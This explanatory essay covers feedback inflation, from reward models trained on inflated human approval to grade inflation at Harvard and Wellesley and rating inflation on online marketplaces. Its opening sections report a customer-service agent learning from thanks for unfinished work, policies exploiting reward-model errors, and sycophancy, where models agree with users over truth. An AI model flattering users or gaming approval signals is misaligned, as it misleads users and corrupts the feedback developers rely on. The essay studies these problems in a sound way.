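# Feedback inflation and its consequences for models trained on human approval

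## Inflated feedback and how approval trains a model

Feedback inflation is a rise in ratings without a matching rise in the quality of what people are rating. In many settings, scores from teachers, customers, employers and paid annotators have gradually risen until most are near the top of the scale. This is an old worry in education and personnel management, and it now matters in machine learning because developers train language models partly on human approval, such as a thumbs-up, a score out of five, a choice between two answers, or sometimes just a "thank you".

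Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, used a small language model as a customer-service agent and trained it every night on that day's conversations. A separate model scored each customer's reaction, and conversations with good scores became training examples. On the second day of one run, a customer asked the agent to cancel all their upcoming flights. The agent did not complete the task, but the customer signed off with "C'est parfait. Merci pour votre aide. That is all I needed." The scoring model gave this reaction 100 out of 100, with 99% confidence, and the failed conversation went into the training set as a success.

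The scoring model had correctly read the customer's thanks as sincere, but the customer could not see the airline's database and so could not know that the job was unfinished. Of the 232 conversations that the larger of Kongsilp's two agents learned from, only 47 had succeeded, and over 30 days its score on test tasks fell from 23% to 4%. Some of that fall had another cause, since the same agent also dropped to 13% when it learned only from real successes. The comparison is cleaner on the airline tasks, which both versions practised. There the agent scored 35% after training on real successes and 2% after training on thanks. Another language model played the customers, and Kongsilp made only three runs of each kind, so these results don't show how often real people thank an assistant for unfinished work.

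Approval can also exceed merit when the person knows the work failed. In Kongsilp's shopping experiments, an agent bought nothing for a simulated shopper, who thanked it warmly "for trying" and left. An earlier version of the scoring model gave that 100 as well. A model that is better at detecting tone can recognize the shopper's politeness, but it can't correct for the airline customer's approval, because that was sincere.

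### Inflation and real improvement

Ratings can also rise because the work has improved, which is not inflation. Telling the two apart requires a measure of quality that doesn't depend on the same raters. Suppose an assistant's average score rises from 4.2 to 4.6 out of five in a year. If judges who apply last year's standard, without knowing which answers are new, give the new answers 4.3, then 0.1 of the rise is improvement and 0.3 is inflation. Kongsilp could run this kind of check because the benchmark inspected the database after every conversation. Most settings have no such independent measure, and much of the debate about inflation is over what could replace it.

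A cluster of high scores is weaker evidence of inflation than it looks. Tumeh, Fekri and Almolla (2026), in *Rater Behavior as an Enactment Condition in Nursing Performance Appraisal*, caution against treating a narrow band of scores as automatic proof of poor measurement. Nurses of similar ability would also receive similar scores, and an appraisal that only has to certify competence does not need to rank them.

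Saying that ratings are high is different from saying that they have risen. The first claim is about leniency, a rater's tendency to score above what the work merits by the scale's own definitions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a sample five-point scale for judging answers, on which a 3 means "acceptable, but nothing special". If raters average 4.7 on that scale, either most of the answers they saw were excellent or the raters were lenient, and a month of ratings plus an independent check of the answers would show which. Showing inflation requires ratings on the same scale over a long period, along with some record of quality. Ratings can be lenient without inflating, as in a marketplace whose sellers have averaged 4.8 since the first week. They can also inflate without ending up lenient, as when a department's harsh graders relax until they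 are fair.

### Uniform leniency, scale compression and uneven leniency

Leniency is uniform when it lifts every item by the same amount. *Cognitive Diagnostic Models for Rater Effects* sets out the standard model of this used in the study of examinations. The log-odds that a rater awards a score of k rather than k − 1 equal θ − β − η, where θ is the ability of the person being assessed, β is the difficulty of that step of the scale on that item, and η is the rater's severity. A lenient rater has a negative η, which is the same for everyone they judge. The article later relaxes this strong assumption, since real raters probably fluctuate from one judgment to the next.

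Scale compression occurs when ratings crowd into a few values, usually at the top, so that work of different quality gets the same score. Researchers who study clinical examinations call it range restriction. *Item response theory model highlighting rating scale of a rubric* attributes it to examiners' reluctance to use the whole scale, which makes stronger and weaker candidates hard to distinguish.

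Uneven leniency raises the ratings of some kinds of item more than others. For example, *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) reports that users in logs of real chatbot conversations tended to praise a model when it complied with an improper request instead of refusing.

A user with a mistaken belief asks a question that a model could answer in four ways. The scores are made up and run from 1 to 10.

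| Answer | Merited score | Uniform leniency | Scale compression | Uneven leniency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct and full, contradicts the user | 8 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| B: correct but thin, contradicts the user | 6 | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| C: half right, agrees with the user | 5 | 7 | 10 | 9 |
| D: wrong, agrees with the user | 3 | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| Average | 5.5 | 7.5 | 9.5 | 7.5 |

The uniformly lenient rater adds 2 points to every answer, which preserves the order of the answers and the gaps between them. The rater in the compression column adds 5 points to every answer, but the scale stops at 10, so A, B and C tie. Uniform leniency becomes compression when it is large enough to push scores past the top of the scale. The unevenly lenient rater adds 4 points to any answer that agrees with the user, so the half-right C beats the correct A, and D, which is simply wrong, beats B.

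Uniform and uneven leniency both produce an average of 7.5 here, so anyone who looked only at the average would miss that the uneven rater had scrambled the ranking.

Uniform leniency can still do harm, though, when a system uses a fixed cut-off. A system that keeps every answer scoring 7 or more would keep only A on merit, but would keep A, B and C if the rater added 2 points to every score. Kongsilp's agent used roughly this sort of cut-off, learning from any conversation that drew a reaction on the "yes" side of a line.

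### From judgments to a trained model

Developers collect human judgments in two main formats. A pointwise rating is a score or a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for a single response. A pairwise comparison is a judgment of which of two responses is better. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback on generated text, notes that single scores are easy to use but may not distinguish outputs of similar quality, and that rankings tend to be easier to collect. According to Lambert, developers commonly train on rankings. The two formats can overlap. Some developers make pairs out of ratings by matching the top-scoring response to a prompt with a lower-scoring one. When annotators record how much better one response is, on a scale of five or eight steps, developers often keep only which response they preferred before training.

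Judgments also differ in how deliberately people give them. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) separate explicit feedback, which a person gives consciously, from implicit feedback, which a system has to infer from things like facial expressions or passing remarks. Thanking a chatbot falls somewhere between the two. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) count gratitude among nine signs of satisfaction in *WildFeedback*, their method for turning ordinary conversations into preference data.

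Not every feedback channel leans positive. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi et al., 2026) sorted 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a large public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. About 82% carried no explicit verdict on the previous answer, 17% were negative and 1% positive. People who type a second message mostly want something else or want something fixed. Whether feedback is inflated depends on who gives it and how, and feedback from a thumbs-up button may differ considerably from feedback in a chat log.

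Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the standard way of turning these judgments into behaviour. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (a survey for statisticians that shares its title with Lambert's book), describe three stages:

1. Developers take a language model that has learned to predict text and fine-tune it on good example answers, many of them written by people.
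2. Annotators compare pairs of the model's answers, and developers fit a reward model to the results. This is usually another language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number, a prediction of how much people would approve of a given response.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy, the rule by which the language model chooses what to say, so that its answers score highly with the reward model.

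The third stage trains the policy π to maximise the average of r(x, y) − τ·KL(π‖π_ref), where r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x. KL measures how far the policy has drifted from π_ref, normally the model from the first stage, and τ sets how heavily that drift is penalised. Developers include the penalty because the reward model makes errors, and an unconstrained policy will learn to exploit them.

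In the third stage, the policy trains against the reward model's predictions of approval, and no person judges the individual answers. The reward model therefore applies any habit it has picked up from the annotators to every answer the policy tries.

RLHF is now only one of the methods developers use in the final stages of training a model. Lambert lists it alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether, for example, a mathematical answer is right. Human approval therefore matters most where no program can check the output, as with advice, tone, explanations and feedback on someone's work. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on pairs of ranked responses, but the rankings still come from somebody's judgment.

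The usual link between comparisons and rewards is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

The left side is the probability that a person picks response A over response B. r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two responses, and σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give σ(0) = 0.5. If we treat the merited scores in the table as rewards and compare A with C, we get σ(8 − 5) = σ(3) ≈ 0.95, so a person should pick A about 95% of the time. Training works backward from people's choices, adjusting the rewards to make those choices as probable as possible. Each comparison contributes a loss of −log σ(r_winner − r_loser), which here is about 0.05 if the annotator picks A and about 3.05 if the annotator picks C.

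The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so uniform leniency has no effect. If a rater adds 2 points to both answers, the difference is still 10 − 7 = 3 and the probability is still 95%. With the compressed scores, the difference is 10 − 10 = 0 and the probability drops to 50%, so the scores no longer show that A is better. With the uneven scores, the difference is 8 − 9 = −1, and σ(−1) is about 0.27. A reward model fitted to judgments like these would learn that the half-right, agreeable answer is better.

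This arithmetic assumes that people carry their scoring habits over into comparisons, which they may not. Someone who would have given both A and C a 10 can still prefer one when forced to choose, so comparisons offer some protection against compression. They offer much less against uneven leniency, because a person who likes agreement will pick the answer that agrees. Comparisons can also be wrong. A textbook chapter in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a labeller who rewards confidence in a wrong answer.

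Not all reward models learn from pairs. Peng and colleagues trained theirs on pointwise labels, from 1 for explicit rejection to 4 for explicit satisfaction, partly so that scores would be comparable across questions and a single threshold could filter out unacceptable answers. If the labels are uniformly lenient, such a model learns to score every answer too high. This doesn't change which of several answers scores best, but it does affect which answers pass the threshold.

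### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is affirming or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. *The Social Sycophancy Scale (2026)* traces the current usage to several writers. Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2021 of systems that would do whatever makes people happy in the short term. Ethan Perez and colleagues observed in 2022 that language models tend to repeat a user's preferred answer. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues defined sycophancy as giving responses that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones, which has become a popular definition.

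*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) proposes three conditions for calling a response sycophantic: the user gives a cue that invites alignment, the response moves towards that cue, and independent judgment or proper correction suffers as a result. Agreement or warmth alone is not enough. A response can be sycophantic without containing a false statement, for instance by praising a business plan and leaving out the flaw that will make it fail. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) uses a narrower definition that is easier to measure. It counts agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim is wrong and the model correctly answers a neutrally worded version of the question, which rules out ignorance. It also treats flattering praise as a separate behaviour from false agreement.

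Sycophancy is a model behaviour, seen in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. The Bradley–Terry arithmetic shows how uneven leniency among raters could lead to it, but empirical evidence is needed to establish whether it does, and how strongly.

### Kinds of evidence

Long records, such as decades of college transcripts, are the natural place to look for a rise in ratings because little else covers enough years, but they seldom show why scores rose. Field experiments are better for finding causes. A platform changes one rule for a random share of its users, such as who can see a rating, and compares the resulting scores. The result is specific to that platform and rule. In a laboratory, a researcher can hold quality fixed by showing every rater the same essay or learning agent while varying the rater's situation, but the stakes are low and the sessions short.

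If annotators' generosity adds the same constant to every score, the constant drops out of the Bradley–Terry formula, but it is quite uncertain whether real annotators' generosity is anything like a constant. Data from deployed assistants come closest to capturing approval from people with real problems, but they usually lack a database for checking whether the job got done. Kongsilp had such a database, but the airline's customers did not.

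## The record of college grades

The average grade at American colleges was about 2.4 in 1960, a little above a C+ on the usual 4-point scale. By 2006 it was about 3.0, or a B, according to a national series cited in *The Effects of an Anti-Grade-Inflation Policy at Wellesley College* (Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana, 2014). *Why Have College Completion Rates Increased?* (Denning, Eide and colleagues, 2022) notes that grades hardly moved between the early 1970s and the early 1990s. They then rose by more than 16% at four-year public and nonprofit colleges between 1990 and 2020, according to US Department of Education figures reported in *Harvard admits it was too easy to get A grades, vows crackdown* (Willingham, 2026).

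Harvard is an extreme case with unusually good records. In *Re-Centering Academics at Harvard College*, Claybaugh (2025), the college's dean of undergraduate education, reports that A's made up 24% of all grades in 2005, 40.3% in 2015 and 60.2% in 2025. Grades rose slowly in the early 2010s and faster later in the decade, jumped during the year of remote teaching, and then levelled off. A faculty committee counted only letter grades in Harvard College's *A proposal for updating grading policies* (2026), and found that two-thirds were straight A's and almost 85% were A's or A-minuses.

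With so many grades at the top, the average no longer distinguishes students. The cutoff for Harvard's highest honours was 3.989 out of 4 in 2025, and the committee writes that eligibility now depends on averages carried to five decimal places. One prize goes to the top-honours graduate with the highest average, and the number of winners has risen steeply since 2010 because more students tie at 4.0. The committee thinks the small remaining gaps reflect chance in grading more than differences in the students' work.

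### Whether students improved

Denning and colleagues used several sets of records to test whether grades rose because students got better. They began with two national surveys, which followed students due to finish high school in 1992 and 2004. Between the two groups, the average first-year college grade rose from 2.44 to 2.65, while the average college entrant's high school maths score fell from the 59th percentile to the 56th. Adjusting for maths scores and family background left an unexplained rise of about 0.3 points, larger than the unadjusted rise.

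They then turned to nine large public universities and a public liberal arts college, where they could hold more things fixed.

| Records | Held fixed | Rise in grade points per year of entry |
|---|---|---|
| Nine universities, entrants 1990–2000 | Nothing | 0.019 |
| Nine universities, entrants 1990–2000 | Background, university, SAT scores, major, first-semester courses | 0.014 |
| Liberal arts college, entrants 2001–2012, all first-year courses | Nothing | 0.025 |
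| Liberal arts college, entrants 2001–2012, all first-year courses | Course, background, final exam score | 0.021 |
| Liberal arts college, two required science courses | Course, background, same score on the same exam | 0.060 |

The last row comes closest to a direct test. In each of the two science courses, nine of the twelve final exams were identical to an exam from another year, and machines or teams of teachers marked them. Students with the same score on the same exam got better grades if they entered college later. At 0.06 points a year, the difference between the first and last classes is more than half a grade point.

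The final exam counted for only 20–26% of the course grade, so students may have improved at homework or lab work that the exam didn't measure. If students passed old questions down to the next class, the evidence for inflation would be stronger, because the same score would represent less knowledge in later years. The larger weakness is that the data come from a single college, where grades across all first-year courses rose only about a third as steeply as in the two science courses. Denning and colleagues also cite a 2013 study by Pattison, Grodsky and Muller that found no grade inflation. Their evidence that standards loosened is strong, but it doesn't show that the rise at every college is entirely inflation.

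Grading also loosened for students far from the top. Many colleges dismiss students whose average falls below about 2.0, and 11% more students met that minimum in the later national survey. Graduation rates rose by 3.8 percentage points between the two surveys. Denning and colleagues attribute 3.6 of those points to higher first-year grades in a statistical breakdown, which they caution isn't a clean causal estimate.

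Claybaugh has no comparable test for Harvard. Nearly all the faculty her office surveyed were seriously concerned about grading, and they saw a mismatch between grades and the quality of student work. But students reported working 6.30 hours per course outside class in 2025, up from 5.55 in 2015, so they may have earned some of the additional A's. The grading committee argues that a growing share of A's would be inflation even then, because Harvard's rules reserve the A for "extraordinary distinction", which the committee treats as a comparison with other students. On that reading, if students in general do better work, the standard for an A should rise and the number of A's should stay the same. If an A meant mastery of the material, a class that learned more could fairly earn more A's.

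### What strictness costs a teacher

About half of the faculty in Claybaugh's survey said they could not give students the grades they had earned, and the rest said they could do so only with difficulty. These teachers say they know their grades are too high. Her office chose people with a wide view of grading, such as directors of undergraduate studies and teachers of large introductory courses, so the split may differ among faculty at large.

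Teachers face a collective action problem. Stuart Shieber, the committee's chair, said in Harvard FAS's *Faculty decisively approve grading changes* that "everyone saw it, but no one faculty member could fix it alone." A teacher who grades strictly while colleagues don't will lose students to them. Fewer students mean fewer teaching jobs for the department's graduate students and a weaker case for hiring new faculty. Strict grading produces transcripts that employers can rely on, but that benefit is spread across the whole college, and one strict course adds very little to it. Each teacher therefore has a reason to be lenient whatever the others do, even if all would prefer a college where everyone was strict.

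From fall 2004, Wellesley, a women's college near Boston, required the average grade in introductory and intermediate courses with at least ten students to be no higher than 3.33, a B+. Most science departments and economics already graded below that limit, so only the more generous departments had to change. Butcher and colleagues estimated the drawbacks of stricter grading by comparing the two groups of departments before and after the policy, using 104,454 grades from 1998 to 2008.

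The policy cut grades in the generous departments by 0.17 points relative to the others. Straight A's had been 29% of grades there, and the chance of getting one fell by 14 percentage points. Teachers gave more B's instead, with no increase in grades of C-minus or below. Enrolment in the affected courses fell by about 19% and the number of students majoring in those departments by about 30%. There was no such drop in advanced courses, which the policy didn't cover, so it is less likely that students were leaving these subjects for some other reason.

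These losses are also relative. A student who switched from history to economics lowered one group's count and raised the other's, so the figures overstate how much a strict department would lose if its students had nowhere easier to go. That overstatement matters less for a lone strict teacher, whose students do have easier options.

The grade cuts affected some students more than others. Black students' grades in the affected departments dropped by 0.36 points, about twice the average drop, and grades for students with the lowest verbal test scores dropped by 0.30. Butcher and colleagues suggest that the policy exposed gaps in performance that compressed grades had hidden, which would have given the college better information about who needed help. They also acknowledge that pressure over grades may itself have made some students do worse.

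Departments had differed in generosity long before the policy. At least three exceeded the B+ line by a third of a letter grade, while chemistry and mathematics fell below it. This uneven leniency can mislead a student with a B in chemistry and an A in Spanish about where their talent lies. Butcher and colleagues mention one explanation, which is that a wrong answer in mathematics is easier to point out than a weak argument in an essay, and marking it down is easier to defend.

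### When students rate their teachers

Harvard made student course evaluations compulsory in 2008, and Claybaugh reports that instructors, especially those without tenure, now worry about them a great deal. Many believe that tough grading will lead to bad scores, but Harvard's own analysis found that grades predict these scores only slightly and that workload doesn't predict them at all.

A correlation like this can't show whether lenient grading causes good ratings, because a good teacher may produce both higher grades and happier students. Wellesley's policy provides better evidence, since it lowered grades for reasons unrelated to any one teacher's skill. Average ratings in the affected departments fell by 0.11 on a four-point scale, and the share of students who strongly recommended their teacher fell by 5 percentage points from 61%. Some students may have been punishing teachers for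 the policy itself. Either way, the effect is real but modest, and Harvard's instructors seem to fear their evaluations more than an effect of this size justifies. That fear can still lead them to give higher grades.

This pressure might do some good if students rewarded only good teaching. In *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, Carrell and West (2010) examined what students reward in their ratings at the US Air Force Academy, which randomly assigns students to teachers in required courses. Their data cover 10,534 students, 2,820 class sections and 421 teachers between 2000 and 2007. All sections of introductory calculus took the same exams. Each teacher marked one question for every student, so a lenient teacher couldn't give their own students an advantage. All students then had to take courses that build on calculus, such as aeronautics and electrical engineering.

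Carrell and West estimated how much each calculus teacher added to students' results in calculus and in the later courses, then compared both estimates with the students' ratings of the teachers. Teachers who added more to calculus results tended to get better ratings (a correlation of 0.36), while those who added more to later results tended to get worse ones (−0.31). The teacher who ranked last for later results ranked sixth in student ratings.

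Carrell and West suspect that some teachers taught closely to the exam, which helped students at the time, while others taught the subject more broadly. Less experienced teachers' students did better in calculus and worse in later courses, which fits that account. But the differences were small, and having a teacher one standard deviation better than average changed a student's results by about 5% of a standard deviation. The estimated link between a teacher's effect on calculus and their effect on later courses was also too imprecise to distinguish from zero. In an earlier version that covered more subjects, Carrell and West concluded only that ratings were "poor predictors" of later results. It is safer to conclude that a high rating is weak evidence of lasting learning than that students penalise teachers who produce it, a stronger claim that rests mainly on calculus.

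The problem in this study is that students rated a course when it ended, before they could find out how well it had prepared them for the next one. The study doesn't show that lenient marking wins good ratings, because the calculus teachers had no control over grades.

### Attempts to bring grades down

Claybaugh's list of earlier reforms is discouraging. Yale circulated data about grades among its faculty, and grades stayed high. Cornell and Dartmouth printed each course's median grade on transcripts, hoping that students would risk harder courses if employers could see the context. At Cornell, students could also use the medians to find leniently graded courses. Butcher and colleagues cite research showing that more students then chose those courses, which sped up inflation.

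Hard limits on high grades worked while they lasted. Princeton adopted a 35% limit on A-range grades in 2004 and dropped it a decade later, after critics said it hurt students competing for jobs and graduate places. Inside Higher Ed quoted a Princeton statement that the numerical targets "were undermining our goals rather than advancing them". Wellesley, whose students had complained about online job applications that rejected anyone with an average below 3.5, eventually lifted its cap too. According to Axios' *Harvard votes on limiting "A" grades*, worries about stress and quotas contributed to both reversals, but Princeton's review found no measurable harm to its graduates' competitiveness.

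These colleges faced the strict teacher's problem on a larger scale. If one college lowers its grades alone, its students must compete against students from other colleges whose grades are still inflated. Butcher and colleagues call this "unilateral disarmament" and suggest that colleges consider acting together.

Harvard's faculty voted 458 to 201 in May 2026 to try a cap on A's. From fall 2027, instructors may give A's to at most 20% of the students in a course, plus four more. That allows six A's in a ten-person seminar and 24 in a lecture course of 100. A-minuses and lower grades have no limit. The committee expected A's to settle at about 34% of grades, including the extra four per course. About 60% of courses already complied with the cap.

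The faculty also voted 498 to 157 to replace the grade average with an average percentile rank for internal honours and prizes. A student in position r from the bottom of a class of n gets a percentile rank of (r − 1)/(n − 1), and students with the same grade share the average of their positions. If a ten-person seminar gives six A's and four A-minuses, the A students share position 7.5 and get 6.5/9, or 72%, while the A-minus students share position 2.5 and get 1.5/9, or 17%. If all ten students get an A, they each get 50%.

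Grading a whole class generously therefore doesn't improve its students' chances of honours. But the rank can't show differences between students that a teacher never recorded, so the new rules encourage teachers to submit their underlying scores along with the letter grades.

### Objections to the cap

In a student association survey, 85% of respondents opposed Harvard's cap on A grades, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Faculty Approve a Cap on A Grades*. A common fear is that students will stop helping each other. Richard Thomas, a classicist who has taught small classes at Harvard for almost 50 years, expects "cut-throat competition" in them. Stephanie Burt, an English professor who voted for the cap, accepts that it will discourage collaboration in some courses and calls this "a price worth paying". In *Fewer A's Shouldn't Mean Fewer Friends*, Yu (2026), a student, argues that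 students will still need one another because many problem sets are too hard to do alone.

The hardest objection to answer concerns courses that admit only strong students. The Harvard Crimson editorial *Where the Grade Cap Falls Flat* (2026) argues that a common standard for grades does not require a common distribution. In a class such as Mathematics 55, whose students are all well prepared, the cap may deny an A to someone who would easily earn one elsewhere. The four extra A's help small classes like this, but percentile ranks have the same flaw as the cap because they compare students only with their classmates.

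A course can escape the cap by grading everyone as satisfactory or unsatisfactory, but it then drops out of the percentile ranks and can't recognise outstanding work. The grading committee had proposed a "satisfactory-plus" grade to recognise such work. In Harvard College's *Revisions to Proposal for Updating Grading Policies* (2026), the committee warned that this grade could also inflate until it became the expected grade. The faculty rejected the new grade by 364 to 292.

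Other critics say that any quota interferes with academic freedom. The committee replies that voluntary restraint would put the first strict teachers at a disadvantage. Its case for a mandatory cap looks a little weaker after fall 2025, when the share of A's fell from 60.2% to 53.4% without one, according to Fox News, which cited the Crimson. Claybaugh's report had come out that October. But the drop covers only one term, and Yale's experience suggests that attention alone may not keep grades down.

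Claybaugh has since urged faculty to follow the cap a year early. Music and other performance courses are moving towards more concrete measures of performance, and some may drop letter grades, according to The Harvard Crimson's *As the Grade Cap Looms, Arts and Performance-Based Classes Prepare to ‘Nudge’* (2026). The philosopher Rinard reports in *I Voted for the Cap on A’s* (2026) that A's in Harvard's philosophy courses rose from 30% in 2015–16 to 66% last year. She is designing exams that will keep A's within the cap but still let everyone who does excellent work earn an A-minus.

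Other universities haven't adopted Harvard's cap. Princeton said in February 2026 that it would not change its policy, Global News reported. Yale is debating its own cap, and an opinion piece in November defended the idea against the charge that it would turn students against each other (The College Fix's *Yale proposal to cap A grades could pit students against each other* (2026)). Harvard will review its policy after three years.

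### What grades reveal about other raters

Some of this probably applies to raters in general. Harvard's teachers knew the work well and many thought their own grades too high, so expertise doesn't prevent inflation when raters suffer for being honest. Written definitions don't prevent it either, since A's became the most common grade while the rules still defined them as marking "extraordinary distinction". And where raters compete for the people they rate, one generous rater puts pressure on the others to be generous too.

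Other features are peculiar to teaching. Teachers grade people they have met every week for months, who may dispute the grade and whose careers may depend on it. Few raters face all of these pressures, although sellers on a marketplace can also complain about a bad review. Grades also reward both effort and mastery. Nearly all the students in Claybaugh's survey described fair grades in terms of effort, and only one mentioned mastering the material. A teacher who gives a hard-working student an A for mediocre work may be applying a standard that those students consider fair. Someone rating a product or a single piece of writing usually sees only the result and has less reason to credit effort.

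## Ratings on online marketplaces

Nearly 90% of UberX trips in Chicago in early 2017 got five stars, and the median eBay seller has 100% positive feedback. Filippas, Horton and Golden cite both figures in *Reputation Inflation* (full draft December 2020; published in *Marketing Science* in 2022), which examines how ratings on such sites became so high. On marketplaces, unlike on college transcripts, the same customer often judges the same job in more than one way, with stars, a written comment and sometimes a private score. If those judgments diverge over the years, better work can't be the only reason ratings rose.

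### The rise in five marketplaces

The main data come from a large online labour market, where employers hire freelancers for remote work such as programming, graphic design and data entry. When a contract ends, the employer rates the worker from 1 to 5 on six things, including skill, quality and communication, and the platform combines these into one score. The average score rose from 3.74 at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, with almost half of the increase in 2007. The share of contracts with a perfect 5 rose from 33% to 85%, and scores below 3, once common, almost disappeared.

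Filippas and colleagues also obtained records from four other marketplaces: a rival labour market, a home-sharing site in four American and European cities, a site for short-term rental of a durable asset, and a service in six American cities that assigns each customer a nearby provider. Average ratings rose in all four, but by much less than in the first marketplace, a few tenths of a star at most. Only the first marketplace had the written comments and private scores that the researchers used to separate inflation from improvement, so the evidence of falling standards comes from that marketplace alone.

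In that marketplace, scores rose similarly for first-time employers, first-time workers, jobs under $100, jobs over $1,000 and the two most common kinds of task. This makes it unlikely that the average went up just because the mix of people or jobs changed. It doesn't rule out that workers in general got better, or that the site got better at matching them to employers.

### Lower standards or happier customers

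Filippas and colleagues used the written comments to estimate how much happier employers had become. They trained a statistical model on 1,492 reviews from the earliest quarter of their data to predict the star score from the words. They then ran the model on later reviews to estimate what score an early employer would have given with the same comment.

Actual scores rose from 3.96 to 4.86 over ten years, but the predicted score rose only to 4.25. The unexplained share of the rise is (4.86 − 4.25)/(4.86 − 3.96), or about two-thirds; the draft's exact estimate is 67.7%. Training the model on 10,555 reviews from a later period instead lowered the estimate to 56.6%.

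Earlier versions gave lower figures. *Reputation in the Long-Run* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2017) attributed at least 35–45% of the increase to lower standards, and the 2019 version of *Reputation Inflation* attributed more than 50%. All three versions use the same marketplace and general method, so the share seems quite sensitive to how the model is built, and 67.7% should not be treated as a precise measurement.

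The paper treats its estimates as lower bounds, because written praise can inflate too. One employer on the site called a job "the most impressive piece of coding in the history of software development". If employers now use "great" for work they used to call "good", the model will count some inflation as higher satisfaction.

The estimate could be too high as well as too low, because comments only roughly reflect how satisfied employers are. Some employers who write "good job" are delighted and others are merely content. If more of them become delighted, the average score that goes with "good job" will rise even though nobody has lowered their standards, and the method will count that rise as inflation.

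A simpler test is to compare identical sentences in reviews from 2008 and 2015. Employers who wrote "terrible" gave an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. It is hard to see how happier employers could explain that increase.

### Candid in private

The platform began asking employers for private feedback in April 2013, according to Quartz's *Good luck leaving your Uber driver less than five stars*. It told them that neither the worker nor other employers would see their answers. At first it asked whether they would hire the worker again for a similar project. Employers answered this question on the same form as the public rating.

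| Would hire again? (private) | Share of employers | Of these, share whose public score was above 4.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Definitely yes | 65.7% | 95.7% |
| Probably yes | 19.4% | 71.3% |
| Probably not | 8.3% | 34.3% |
| Definitely not | 6.6% | 15.7% |

About 15% of employers gave one of the two negative answers in private, but fewer than 4% gave three stars or less in public. Among those who would definitely not hire the worker again, 28.4% gave at least four stars. Hardly anyone praised a worker in private but gave a bad public score.

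From June 2014, the site privately asked employers how likely they were to recommend the worker, on a scale from 0 to 10. Over the next nine months, the average private score fell while the average public score for the same contracts rose slightly, leaving a gap of 3.5 percentage points relative to their starting levels. This is better evidence of inflation than the written comments, since it doesn't depend on a model that reads text. But it covers only nine months late in the site's history, after most of the rise had already happened.

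In March 2015 the platform began showing the average of a worker's private scores on the worker's profile. It updated the average only after five new scores had come in, so that workers couldn't tell who had given which score. A bad private score could now hurt a worker's chances of being hired, but the worker would still have trouble retaliating against the employer who gave it.

Private scores began to rise immediately, while the tone of written comments changed little. In the paper's preferred analysis, the gap between actual scores and those predicted from comments jumped by 0.067 points and then grew by 0.011 points a month, which are small changes on a scale from 0 to 10. The 2019 version projected that the average would reach the top of the scale in about seven years if the trend continued. That projection is a straight-line extrapolation, but the paper's theory implies that inflation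 slows as it proceeds.

Filippas and colleagues infer that employers inflate feedback partly to avoid harming workers, not only because they fear a reaction. The timing supports this, but the platform made the change for everyone at once, so there was no comparison group. They also acknowledge another possible explanation, that workers had a reason to ask employers for good scores once the scores mattered. The 2017 paper mentions a survey in which 20% of employers on the site said they had felt pressure to leave more positive public feedback.

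### How the average climbs

A dislike of harming people explains why ratings are high, but not why they keep rising. The explanation in *Reputation Inflation* has four steps:

1. A low rating harms the seller, because future buyers will pay less or go elsewhere.
2. The rater bears part of that harm, as guilt, as an unpleasant argument or as lost cooperation, and so some dissatisfied raters give a good rating anyway.
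3. Buyers judge a rating against the ratings that other sellers have. On the labour market, a 4 was above average in early 2007 and 0.85 below average in May 2016. As the average rises, the same score does more harm, and raters become more reluctant to give it.
4. Raters move up again, and the process continues until ratings run out of room at the top of the scale.

The formal model is simpler, with only two ratings, good and bad. An employer who gets bad work gives it a good rating if b ≤ c·Δw, where b is what honesty is worth to the employer, Δw is the pay a worker loses from a bad rating, and c is the share of that loss the employer feels.

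In one of the paper's examples, half the workers are strong and succeed at 80% of jobs, while the other half are weak and succeed at 20%. A success is worth 1 to the employer, a failure is worth nothing, and pay equals the expected value of the work. If every employer has rated honestly so far, a worker with a good rating has an 80% chance of being strong and earns 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A worker with a bad rating has a 20% chance of being strong and earns 0.32. The difference in pay, Δw, is therefore 0.36.

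Suppose that b is 0.18 for everyone and that c varies evenly across employers from 0 to 1. Employers with a c above 0.5 would rather lie than give a bad rating. Out of 100 employers, 50 get bad work in the first round and report it honestly. Of those 50, 25 find that honesty wasn't worth it and decide to lie next time. In the second round, 50 jobs fail again, but a quarter of the employers who get bad work now give a good rating. Good ratings rise from 50% to 62.5%, although the work hasn't improved.

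Employers then adjust to the new situation. With a share p of employers honest about bad work, the model gives

Δw = θ(1 − θ)(q_H − q_L)² / (k − pk²)

where θ is the share of strong workers, q_H and q_L are the success rates of strong and weak workers, and k is the share of jobs that fail. With p at 0.75 this comes to 0.09/(0.5 − 0.1875), or 0.288. The penalty has shrunk from 0.36 because a good rating is now weaker evidence of a strong worker. That makes lying less tempting. If the employers with bad work reconsider after each round, good ratings go to 65.6%, then 66.4%, and settle at two-thirds. The quick start and later levelling-off resemble the real data, in which the steepest rise came in 2007.

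The share of good ratings in this example stays well below 100% because every employer gets some benefit, b, from being honest. If b were zero, every employer who felt any part of the worker's loss would lie, and all ratings would end up good. Filippas and colleagues think this outcome is likely when employers are strategic and narrowly self-interested, since the benefit of honesty is small and may be zero.

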